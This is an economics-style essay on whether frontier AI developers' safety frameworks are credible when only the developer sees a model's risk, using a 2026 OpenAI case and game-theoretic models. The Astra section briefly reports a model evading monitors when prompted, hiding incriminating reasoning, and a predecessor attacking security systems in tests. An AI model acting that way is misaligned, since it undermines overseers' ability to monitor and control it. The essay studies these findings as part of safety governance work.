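# Can an AI Developer's Safety Commitments Be Credible When Only the Developer Sees the Risk?

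## Safety policies that depend on what the developer finds out

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents that set out what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At the core of each is a safety policy, a published rule for whether the developer will release a model, restrict it or hold it back at each level of assessed risk.

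The developer also assesses the risk. It is usually the first to learn how dangerous a model is, and sometimes the only one to know, and it earns the revenue if the model goes on sale. The public, meaning everyone outside the company who bears the risk and has some say in whether the company may operate (governments, customers, citizens), has to decide how far to rely on the rule without seeing most of what the developer sees. Whether such a promise should be believed depends partly on the character of the people who make it, but mostly on incentives and information. Economists have studied similar questions for decades.

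Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of conditional safety policies in 2023, gave their general form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release, or even development, until they are. In Karnofsky's example, the "if" part, or tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person he imagines has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and the model gives them a better than 10 percent chance of success. Under the "then" part, the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the learned numbers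 that make up the model, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on a rule like this. Those who expect the capability soon expect the rule to restrict developers soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect the rule to require little more than some tests. But nobody can directly observe whether a model has reached the tripwire. A conclusive experiment would have novices build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Developers instead use stand-ins, most often sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A poor score on an easy test is decent evidence that the model is far from the tripwire, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it, so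 someone who works for the developer has to make a judgment.

### One rule, from test to release

OpenAI has carried out one such rule from start to finish. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. For Critical models, the April 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. In August 2026, a model named Astra triggered this rule.

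OpenAI begins with automated tests, choosing in advance which scores would suggest that a threshold has been crossed. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. Outsiders learned of this quickly, within a day, but only because OpenAI decided to tell them. The test scores were the company's own, and nothing else in public view would have revealed them.

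The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests. Both scores and what the framework calls "holistic judgment" inform its finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the finding the company had reached by 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built an internal version from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two unknown flaws during that test. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. Outsiders could read this summary but could not rerun the internal test or sit in on the group's discussion.

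Next comes a Safeguards Report, which lists the possible routes to harm, the protection against each, how well each protection works, and the risk that remains. For Astra, OpenAI considered two routes: malicious users, and the model itself acting without authorization. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test with decoy targets, Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems, while Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of cases. These are large improvements, but an outsider can't tell from the figures whether they are large enough. The April 2025 text requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number that would count as sufficient, and OpenAI both ran the tests and decided what counted as passing.

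The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. That person may accept the remaining risk and may decide without the group, although a board committee oversees the process and the board can reverse the decision. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level, and the release is the only step in this process that the public can observe directly.

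Outsiders have seen a good deal of evidence about Astra's safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, lists alignment evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside testing organization. OpenAI also published unwelcome findings. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes managed to evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. But OpenAI chooses most of what outsiders see, because under the framework it decides whether a release "warrants" outside testing and may redact what it publishes.

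### What the first authors hoped a promise would do

The idea took public shape in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* came from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that then went by the name ARC Evals. It defined such a policy as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous. METR wanted every policy to cover five things:

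- limits: the observations that would show it was unsafe to continue;
- protections: the measures that current risks call for;
- evaluation: the tests that would give early warning;
- response: a readiness to pause if protections fall behind;
- accountability: ways for outsiders to verify that the developer does what it promised, or to notice if it doesn't.

Anthropic had put the first version of its own policy into effect a week earlier, on 19 September, after METR had been consulting several parties on the idea. OpenAI's first framework followed on 18 December, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Google DeepMind's early version was looser. As Karnofsky pointed out in his Carnegie Endowment primer, it named critical capability levels and protections but left the company to match them case by case. All of these documents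 have changed since, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

METR hoped that committing in advance would lead developers to work out early which protections they needed, and would give governments tested practices on which to build regulation. It also hoped that adopting a policy would be a "strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice danger and react properly. Looking back after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had also hoped to influence its own conduct, since a large and growing company would have to build safeguards in time if they were a condition of launching a model. Anthropic also expected competitors to copy the policy, and evidence from a crossed threshold to persuade governments to act.

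The policy seems to have had some effect inside the company. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and although this is the company's own account, the filters do exist. The policy was less successful at persuading others, as had been hoped, because the test results were ambiguous. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The developer therefore knows more than the public about how dangerous a model is, but can still be uncertain.

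METR said outright that voluntary promises would not be enough and could not replace regulation. Karnofsky expected long-run success to depend on qualified outside auditors and legal backing, because voluntary commitments could not be relied on to keep companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities".

### Meaning it, still wanting it, and getting caught

People arguing about safety policies tend to conflate three questions. Does the developer mean the promise when it makes it? Will it still want to keep the promise once it knows the risk? Could anyone tell if it broke the promise?

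A company can make a safety promise sincerely and still break it. Critics who dismiss a policy as public relations doubt that the company means it, and defenders who point to how worried the company's staff obviously are answer only that doubt. Suppose a developer sincerely promises to hold back any model that crosses some threshold. A year later a model crosses it, the model is the most valuable thing the company has ever made, and the safeguards need another six months. The company now has a strong reason to break its promise, even though it meant it at the time. A thoroughly cynical company, meanwhile, will keep its word if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it.

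Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a developer has followed its policy. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look minor. But the public learned of them because Anthropic disclosed them. An outsider would have had little chance of spotting a missing technique in an internal test, and a company with a worse lapse would have less reason to publish it. If a developer reports no lapses, that is therefore weak evidence that it has followed its policy.

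A promise can also fail the public even if the developer keeps it. If outsiders cannot distinguish a company that means its policy and follows it from one that does neither, a cautious government has no good reason to treat the two differently.

### The economist's terms

A fact is private information if it bears on a decision and only one side knows it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" and proposes regular reporting to narrow it. For a safety policy, the most important private information is the hidden risk, which is what the developer has learned about a model's danger that outsiders cannot observe. To keep the reasoning simple, this section treats the hidden risk as either high or low. Real test results are unclear, so "high" means that the developer's best assessment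 is high risk, not that the developer is certain.

There are three moments at which a developer can take stock. Before learning, it does not know whether the model will prove dangerous, and a promise of restraint looks cheap, because it will cost something only if the tests come out badly. After learning, the developer knows which case it is in. After acting, the consequences arrive, and outsiders may discover something and punish it. For Astra the framework dates from April 2025, the news from August 2026 and the release from September. An ex post deviation is a departure from the announced policy after the developer has learned the risk, because departing has become more profitable. (Textbooks often reserve "ex post" for the last of the three moments and call the middle one "interim".)

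In everyday speech, a commitment is a firm statement of intent. Economists use the word for an arrangement that removes the option of changing course or penalizes it. A builder's promise to finish by June becomes a commitment in this sense if the builder signs a contract with a large penalty for each week of delay. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without penalty, whether it is true or false, and that binds nobody. It can still be believable when the speaker has no reason to lie, as when two people want to meet and one says "I'll be at the station." But the listener learns nothing from cheap talk if the speaker would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

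A rule is incentive-compatible if each party does best by following it truthfully, given what that party knows. Write V(action, risk) for everything the developer expects to gain or lose from an action at a given level of hidden risk, with revenue, lawsuits, reputation and its own conscience all counted. Take the simplest safety policy, which is to release a low-risk model and hold a high-risk one. It is incentive-compatible when two conditions are true:

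V(hold, high) ≥ V(release, high)

V(release, low) ≥ V(hold, low)

A developer with a safe model usually wants to release it, so the lower condition is rarely a problem. Policies fail when the upper condition does not hold. Publishing a policy does not by itself change any of the four values. If the upper condition was false before the announcement, and the announcement adds no penalty, staff anger or loss of trust for a breach, the condition is still false and the policy is cheap talk. A commitment changes the values or removes the option to release. Anthropic hopes its policy will work as an internal forcing function, which would change the values because employees who joined a company for its safety policy can make a breach more damaging to the company, though it is hard to judge from outside how much more.

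The same test applies to METR's hope for a reliable signal. A signal separates careful developers from careless ones only if it is harder or more expensive for the careless ones to send, and almost any company can publish a document.

### Why the developer is the principal

Economists usually describe relationships of this kind as between a principal, who proposes the terms, and an agent, who accepts or refuses them and then acts. In the standard story, the agent knows something the principal does not. For example, an insurer writes a policy for a driver whose habits it cannot see, or a regulator sets a price for a utility whose costs it does not know. The principal tries to write terms that lead the agent to reveal what it knows.

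In safety policies, the AI developer is the principal and the public is the agent. The developer chooses which dangers to track, sets the thresholds, designs the tests, decides which safeguards suffice and amends the document when it sees fit. The public can accept this arrangement, by buying the product or letting the company operate, or resist it. Where a regulator sets the thresholds itself, the government is the principal and the developer is the agent. Laws in some places now require large developers to publish a framework, but the developer still writes most of what goes into it.

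The developer both writes the rules and holds the private information, which makes it what economists call an informed principal. Unlike an insurer's terms, which reveal nothing to drivers about their own habits, a developer's terms may reveal something to the public about its models, if the developer already knows what it has built when it writes them. In August 2026, within two weeks of announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Anyone reading rules written at such a time has to consider what the developer had already seen.

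## A worked model of when the promise will be broken

A small numerical example is enough to work out when a developer will break its safety policy, and what would stop it. A developer is building a model whose hidden risk will turn out to be high with probability 0.2 and low with probability 0.8. What each side gains or loses depends on that risk and on whether the developer releases the model:

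| | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Release a low-risk model | 10 | 10 |
| Release a high-risk model | 4 | −60 |
| Hold the model, whatever its risk | 0 | 0 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Most of what follows assumes only that the developer gains something even from releasing a high-risk model and that the public loses far more from a high-risk release than it gains from a safe one. The developer's 4 is net of its expected losses.

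The developer first publishes a policy of releasing the model only if the risk is low. It writes the policy before it has any test results, so the policy contains no information about the model. The public then decides whether to let the developer operate. If the public refuses, both sides receive a payoff of 0. If it agrees, the developer finishes the model, learns the risk, and either releases the model or withholds it. The public can see that a model has been released, but not how risky it is.

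### How both sides end up with nothing

If the developer keeps its policy, it releases the model 80 percent of the time, and each side expects 0.8 × 10 = 8. But nothing in the example holds the developer to the policy. When it learns that the risk is high, it still gets 4 from releasing the model and 0 from withholding it, so it releases. An unbound developer therefore always releases and expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, while the public expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. The public can calculate this before it gives permission, so it refuses, and both sides get 0.

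A developer that the public trusted would gain an extra 0.8 from being free to break its promise. But the public can see that the developer has this freedom, so the developer loses the whole 8. It should therefore want someone to bind it to the promise, and should be willing to pay almost 8 for that. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) starts with a shopkeeper in the same position, who knows whether a product is defective but profits from any sale. Customers who would buy a sound product may walk away, because the shopkeeper might also recommend a defective one.

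Whether the public refuses depends on how likely high risk is. If the chance of high risk is p, the public expects 10(1 − p) − 60p, or 10 − 70p, from an unbound developer. That is positive whenever p is below 1/7, about 14 percent. At 10 percent, the public would give permission and expect 3, compared with 9 from a developer that kept its word. The developer would expect 9.4 instead of 9. So if high risk is unlikely enough, the developer gains from being unable to commit, and the public is worse off.

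In practice, governments and customers have mostly let AI developers operate. Perhaps they think the danger is small, or think it fairly likely that developers will keep their word. Or perhaps the public doesn't decide as one body. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models households that decide whether to buy an AI product. Each household weighs the product's usefulness against its price and the harm it expects from its own use. It ignores the harm from other people's use because not buying wouldn't prevent it. Every customer can then be right to buy while the public as a whole loses. Only a government can refuse on everyone's behalf, and if it doesn't, the developer's payoff is 8.8 and the public's is −4.

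The problem can also arise when people calculate less carefully than those in the example. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users and developers who gradually adopt whatever strategies have worked well. In that model, unsafe development becomes attractive if complying with safety requirements costs more than the expected consequences of getting caught, even if users monitor developers at first.

### What words alone can do

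The developer could offer to report what it finds and let the report decide. Let x_low be the probability that the model comes out after a report of low risk, and x_high the probability after a report of high risk. Suppose the public can even enforce this, with a lock that opens or stays shut according to the report. The developer will report truthfully only if both of these hold:

10 x_low ≥ 10 x_high (when the risk is low)

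4 x_high ≥ 4 x_low (when the risk is high)

Together they force x_low and x_high to be equal. Without money or evidence, only a policy that ignores the risk is incentive-compatible. If the model is released with probability x regardless of the report, the public's expected payoff is −4x, so its best choice is x = 0. That amounts to a ban, which again leaves both sides with a payoff of zero.

A more elaborate procedure, such as one with questionnaires or several rounds of reports, would not help. Laffont and Martimort (2001) give the standard proof of the revelation principle in *The Theory of Incentives I*. Under this principle, a simple arrangement in which an informed party just reports the truth can reproduce whatever that party would do under a complicated one, so ruling out the simple arrangements rules out the rest. The principle assumes that someone can hold the parties to the procedure,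 as lecture notes from MIT stress. In this example that assumption favors the developer, because even fewer policies would work without it.

This is the worst case of a well-known result about cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies a better-informed sender, who can send any message without penalty, and a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side could gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender in effect divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. The sender can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

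Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, works through a numerical example that is easy to put in safety terms. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The public wants the strictness of the safeguards to match the risk, the developer always wants them 0.1 looser, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The developer can then credibly convey only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The public chooses a strictness of 0.35, the middle of the lower range, if it hears "below", and 0.85 if it hears "above". A developer whose risk is exactly 0.7 would like 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the developer wanted the safeguards looser by 0.25 or more, the public could learn nothing from its messages.

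In the running example, the two sides are further apart than that. The public can only allow the release or block it, and the developer wants the release whatever the risk. Wolitzky lists this among the cases in which every equilibrium is uninformative. The developer's word would be informative if releasing a high-risk model gave it a payoff below 0, because it would then want to hold such a model back anyway.

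A real developer that puts a false statement in a system card risks a lawsuit or a leak, and many of its employees would refuse to write it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, as one end of a continuum. At the other end is hard evidence, which the developer can withhold but can't fake. In between, lying is possible but carries a penalty. In the example, the penalty for a false report of low risk would have to be more than 4, on top of the losses already counted, to change anything.

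### A fee that only a safe model can repay

The developer wants to release both kinds of model, but it values releasing a safe one at 10 and an unsafe one at 4. Its willingness to pay can prove how much it wants a release, which its statements cannot do.

Suppose the developer must pay a fee, F, whenever it releases a model, whatever the risk. Releasing a low-risk model then earns it 10 − F, and releasing a high-risk one earns it 4 − F, so with any fee between 4 and 10 it will release the low-risk model and hold the high-risk one. At a fee of 5, for example, a low-risk release earns the developer 5, while a high-risk release would lose it 1. The developer now keeps its promise without anyone inspecting the model, because enforcing the fee only requires someone to notice the release and collect the money.

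With that fee, the developer expects 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the public expects its 8 plus 4 in fees. The developer gets half of what it would get if people took its word, but without a fee it gets nothing, so it has reason to ask for one. The public could return the 4 as a fixed payment, made whether or not a model is released. Both sides would then expect 8, and the developer would still prefer to hold back a dangerous model.

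Oddly, the developer pays under this scheme only when it releases safe models. Geffner's shopkeeper instead offers a guarantee that pays out only if the product proves defective. A guarantee of more than 4 on high-risk releases would deter the developer in the same way and cost it nothing on safe ones, but someone would have to establish afterwards whether the model had been high-risk. And a developer that can offer guarantees won't necessarily offer good ones. Geffner proves that if only the informed side can make such promises, the two sides' joint payoff in the worst equilibrium is only what the best single action, taken regardless of the facts, would give them. With the running example's payoffs, that action is to release everything, for a joint total of 8.8 − 4 = 4.8, compared with 16 if the developer keeps to its policy.

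A government would have to know roughly where the range of workable fees lies, even if it is as wide as 4 to 10. If the market grew and the developer's gains tripled, to 30 for a safe model and 12 for a dangerous one, a fee of 5 would stop neither.

The range also shrinks when the developer is unsure about the risk, as real developers usually are. Suppose that after its tests, the developer puts the chance of high risk at r. Releasing is then worth 10 − 6r to the developer and 10 − 70r to the public. If r is 1/2, the developer expects 7 from a release, so it pays the fee of 5 and goes ahead, while the public expects −25. The public would want the developer to hold whenever r is above 1/7. At r = 1/7, a release is still worth about 9.1 to the developer, so the fee has to be about that much, near the top of the range, to make the developer release exactly when the public would want it to. A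 fee that high leaves the developer very little, and setting it modestly too high would block safe models too.

The effect of a fee also depends on what the developer believes, which may be wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their products do to others. Charging such a developer for actual damage deters it too little, because the developer expects to owe less than everyone else thinks it will. A tax set in advance could correct for the optimism, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believed, and the developer would gain by pretending to be more pessimistic than it was. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that required testing followed by a regulator's approval does better than a simple tax. In their model, though, everyone sees the test results, so no risk is visible only to the developer when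 the regulator decides whether to approve.

### When the dangerous model is worth more

The fee works only in the ordinary case, where a dangerous model is worth less to its developer than a safe one. The example becomes the reversed case, where a dangerous model is worth more, if the developer's gain from a high-risk release rises from 4 to 14 and everything else stays the same.

With a fee of 5, the developer now releases both kinds of model, and with a fee of 15 it releases neither. A fee of 12 produces the opposite of what the public wants, because the developer holds back the safe model, which is worth only 10 to it, and releases the dangerous one.

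Perhaps a cleverer scheme would do better, with different payments for different reports. Let t_low and t_high be what the developer pays after reporting low or high risk, with negative numbers standing for subsidies. For truthful reporting, the two incentive constraints are:

10 x_low − t_low ≥ 10 x_high − t_high

14 x_high − t_high ≥ 14 x_low − t_low

Add them together. Both payments appear on both sides, so they cancel, and what remains is:

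(14 − 10)(x_high − x_low) ≥ 0

The dangerous model must therefore be at least as likely to be released as the safe one. The safety policy needs x_low = 1 and x_high = 0, which would make the left side −4. No fee can make this developer hold back only the dangerous model, and neither can a reward for holding a model back. If the public offered 12 for holding a model back, the developer would take the money for the safe model and release the dangerous one.

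Without fees, the public does best by banning both kinds of model. If it charged 9 for every release, it would come out 5 ahead on average, since it would collect 9 and lose 4 from the models. But dangerous models would then be released along with safe ones, and a fee may be poor compensation for a catastrophe.

Economists call this kind of restriction monotonicity. Deriving it is a standard step in mechanism design, the study of rules for people who hold private information. In Laffont and Martimort's version, a firm hires a producer whose costs are either low or high, and only the producer knows which. Adding the two incentive constraints shows that the low-cost producer must produce at least as much as the high-cost one, whatever the firm would prefer. The same logic holds well beyond two types. *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (Tian and Hu, 2024) shows when payments can support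 every monotone rule, without assuming that money simply adds to a party's other gains. In the ordinary case, with 4 in place of 14, the sum becomes (4 − 10)(x_high − x_low) ≥ 0, which the safety policy satisfies.

Monotonicity often does little harm, because the firm wants more from the low-cost producer anyway. But if the low-cost producer makes worse goods, the firm may prefer to buy more from the high-cost one. Laffont and Martimort call this conflict between what the firm wants and what monotonicity requires non-responsiveness, a term from Guesnerie and Laffont (1984). When the conflict is sharp, the firm has to offer everyone the same terms and cannot use what the producer reports. The reversed case has the same structure, because the developer most wants to release the model that the public most wants it to hold back.

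*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies mechanism design to AI. In that paper a regulator writes the rules, while in the running example the developer does. The inequality applies in both cases because it constrains whoever holds the information. Avoiding this constraint requires a charge that depends on the true risk instead of the reported risk, so someone has to find evidence of the true risk.

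### Which case fits frontier AI

Suppose a safe model is worth 10 to its developer. A dangerous model is worth that 10 plus the extra revenue from the dangerous capability, minus the developer's exposure, which is the part of the harm it expects to suffer itself. With no extra revenue and an exposure of 6, the dangerous model is worth 4, which is the ordinary case. With extra revenue of 10 and the same exposure, it is worth 14, which is the reversed case. The dangerous model is worth more than the safe one whenever the extra revenue exceeds the developer's exposure.

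The argument for the ordinary case is that the company's exposure is large. A disaster traced to its model could bankrupt it and harm its own staff along with everyone else. Governments can also act before any disaster happens, and a company that has to switch off its best product loses sales. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its most capable models, the Mythos class, worldwide after a US export control order (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). Late that month, the government let it restore access for selected organizations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*).

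But the government was able to act because it already knew something about what the models could do. A developer that expects the risk to stay hidden has much less to fear. A company also can't lose more than it owns, however great the damage. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer suffers the external harm as one person among many and ignores everyone else's share, so it releases products that are bad for society as a whole.

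The argument for the reversed case is that customers want the dangerous capability. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity directly to its general ability with software, because a model that can understand and change complex programs can also find and fix their flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports two facts that show how closely the model's good and bad uses are linked. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the model's public release, and the UK's AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish.

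People pay for such abilities. Anthropic charged participants in its early-access program $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. It sells a later version to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists at prices starting at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Those prices are lower than the $10 and $50 it charged for Claude Fable 5.1, which it put on general sale in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). So the prices are evidence of demand, but they don't show that buyers pay a premium for the dangerous part.

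How Anthropic split its products doesn't settle the matter either. Its first public version of Mythos, in June 2026, came with guardrails against use in risky areas such as cybersecurity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). An outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic did this out of self-interest, as a developer in the ordinary case would, or to keep its promise against its own interest, as a developer in the reversed case might.

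Such restricted sales soften the conflict, because the developer can earn something from a dangerous model without releasing it to everyone. In the game that Landolt and colleagues analyze, giving defenders a model before attackers can get it is best for both the defenders and the developer. However, their developer cares about the defenders' welfare and commits to its release schedule in advance, so it is never tempted to break a promise. A real developer selling a restricted product still has to compare it with an open release.

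The answer probably differs by danger. A model that sometimes acts without authorization is a nuisance to its buyers, and few lawful customers want one that coaches a novice through making a biological weapon, so the ordinary case seems to fit both. Biology is less clear, though, because life scientists pay for closely related skills. Hacking and the automation of AI research are much harder to separate from what customers want, and the developer is itself eager to use AI that speeds up AI research. The reversed case is more plausible for these two, but nobody outside the companies has the figures to check.

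A government that doesn't know which case it faces can't assume a high fee is a harmless precaution. In the reversed case, raising the fee from 9 to 12 takes the safe models off the market and leaves the dangerous ones on it. The public's expected loss, not counting the fees the government collects, then rises from 4 to 12.

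## When the policy is written after the risk is known

In the worked example, the developer published its policy before it had any test results. A developer that revises its policy after an alarming result, as OpenAI set out to do in August 2026, may reveal the hidden risk through the changes it proposes.

*Neo-Optimum* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2025) gives the example of a seller who knows how good a product is. A buyer may pay more if the contract includes a warranty, partly for the warranty itself and partly because the offer suggests the product is good. A clause in a safety policy can have the opposite effect. If a developer suddenly asks for compensation for any model it holds back, people may wonder whether it has just built one it ought to hold back.

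This makes the best policy harder to find. Normally, a designer looks for the best rules that satisfy the incentive constraints. Here, the rules the developer proposes affect what the public believes, and therefore what it will accept.

### A proposal that gives nothing away

Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, described this dilemma. To conceal its information, a principal must propose the same rules whatever it knows, but what it knows may affect which rules it wants. Suppose a safety policy can include a fee for releasing a model and a payment to the developer for withholding one. A developer with a low-risk model plans to release it and wants a low fee. A developer with a high-risk model may plan to withhold it and wants a large payment. If each asked for the terms that suited it best, the public could infer the model's risk from the request. The public would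 then refuse to pay a developer to withhold a model that it could forbid.

Myerson's solution is the inscrutability principle. Whatever a principal could achieve by proposing different rules in different circumstances, it could also achieve by proposing the same rules in all of them. Suppose a developer would propose policy A if the risk was low and policy B if it was high, and the public would infer the risk correctly and accept in both cases. The developer could instead publish one document that lets it choose between A and B after the public accepts. It would still choose A if the risk was low and B if it was high, because those were already its preferences. The document wouldn't reveal the risk, but the public would accept it, because it would have accepted A knowing the risk was low and B knowing it was high. The outcome is the same, except that the public learns the risk later, when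 the developer chooses.

A policy is inscrutable if the developer would have published the same text after a reassuring test. The principle concerns which outcomes are possible and doesn't imply that developers will write such policies. A hurried revision that deals only with the latest danger could reveal a lot about the risk. Even if the policy is inscrutable, the public will soon learn about the risk if the policy works, because holding back a model shows that the developer found high risk.

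### Commercial secrets and safety secrets

How much writing the policy late matters depends on what kind of private information the developer has. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, studied private values, where the principal's information doesn't directly affect the agent's payoff. A developer that privately learns that a delay would lose it a large contract is in this position. The news changes what the developer wants but not how dangerous the model is, so the public can judge the proposed terms without knowing about the contract.

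Maskin and Tirole found that a principal with a secret of this kind generally does better than it would if the agent knew the secret. The agent only has to find the terms acceptable on average, so the principal can give it slightly more than it needs in one situation and slightly less in another. This advantage disappears if money adds to or subtracts from each side's other gains, as it does in the running example. For private values and money of that kind, Mylovanov and Tröger (2026) prove in *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings* that the solution Myerson proposed for informed principals is also the best the principal could have chosen before learning anything. So a developer with a purely commercial secret need not lose anything by writing its policy after learning the secret.

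Hidden risk is different because it directly affects the public's payoff, as the gap between 10 and −60 in the running example shows. Economists call this "common values", although the two sides may want different things. The public must form a view about the risk to judge a proposal, and the proposal itself may change that view.

### Terms the public would accept whatever it believed

A developer that expects suspicion can look for terms that suspicion would not affect. Myerson calls a mechanism "safe", in a sense unrelated to the safety of AI models, if the principal would follow it truthfully and the agents would go along with it even if they knew what the principal knows. The belief-proof policy offers the best such terms for the developer. Economists call it the Rothschild-Stiglitz-Wilson allocation, after three economists who studied insurance markets. Nishimura (2019) points out in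 *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading* that it is the same as Myerson's best safe mechanism.

In the ordinary case, if the public knew the risk was high, it would want at least 60 to allow a release worth only 4 to the developer. The public also wouldn't pay for a hold, since it could refuse permission for free. The high-risk developer therefore gets 0.

The low-risk developer wants the lowest release fee that still deters a high-risk one, so the belief-proof policy is a release fee of 4. At exactly 4, the high-risk developer is indifferent between releasing and holding, and the example assumes it holds. A fee of 4.01 would make it strictly prefer to hold. With a fee of 4, the low-risk developer gets 10 − 4 = 6 and the high-risk developer gets 0. The public gets 14, including the fee, if the risk is low and 0 if it is high, so it has no reason to refuse the policy, whatever it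 believes about the risk.

In the reversed case, the only belief-proof policy is to hold both models. Any scheme that released the low-risk model would also release the high-risk one, and a public that was sure of high risk would never accept that. At a 20 percent chance of high risk, the public expects to lose 4 from the models themselves, so it would break even if it charged 4 for every release. If the proposal made the public think high risk was even slightly more likely, the public would refuse.

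### Paying the developer to hold

The fee of 4 is a lot for a developer with a low-risk model to pay, and the public could return some of it. Suppose the public is willing to pay the developer as well as charge it, provided that the fees it expects to collect cover the payments it expects to make. The developer proposes to pay 0.8 if it releases the model and to receive 3.2 if it holds the model back. This is the same kind of refund as in the worked example. The developer pays a fee of 4 if it releases the model, and it gets back 3.2, the average amount the fee raises, whether or not it releases.

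A low-risk developer now gets 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. A high-risk developer gets 3.2 whether it holds the model or releases it, so it's still willing to hold. On average the public collects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in fees and pays out 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.64. The table compares this menu with the belief-proof policy and with a third policy that pays more for holding.

| Policy | Low-risk developer | High-risk developer | Public, if risk is low | Public, if risk is high |
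|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 4, no payment | 6 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Fee of 0.8, payment of 3.2 for holding | 9.2 | 3.2 | 10.8 | −3.2 |
| Fee of 2, payment of 8 for holding | 8 | 8 | 12 | −8 |

Both kinds of developer prefer the 0.8 fee with the 3.2 payment to the fee of 4, so the fee of 4 is dominated. Under the standard definition, given in *An Undominated Mechanism for a Class of Informed Principal Problems with Common Values* (Balkenborg and Makris, 2015), a policy is undominated if the public would accept it, the developer would follow it truthfully, and no other such policy leaves one kind of developer better off and none worse off. Myerson proved that a policy that is both safe and undominated is always among his solutions, but the example has no such policy. The fee of 4 is safe but dominated, and the menu that improves on it isn't safe.

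The menu depends on the public continuing to put the chance of high risk at 20 percent, so it isn't safe. If the proposal raised that estimate to 50 percent, the public would expect to collect 0.4 in fees and pay out 1.6. If the public also counted the benefits of a low-risk release, it would accept the menu up to a 77 percent chance of high risk. But if it were certain the risk was high, it would be paying 3.2 for something it could have for nothing.

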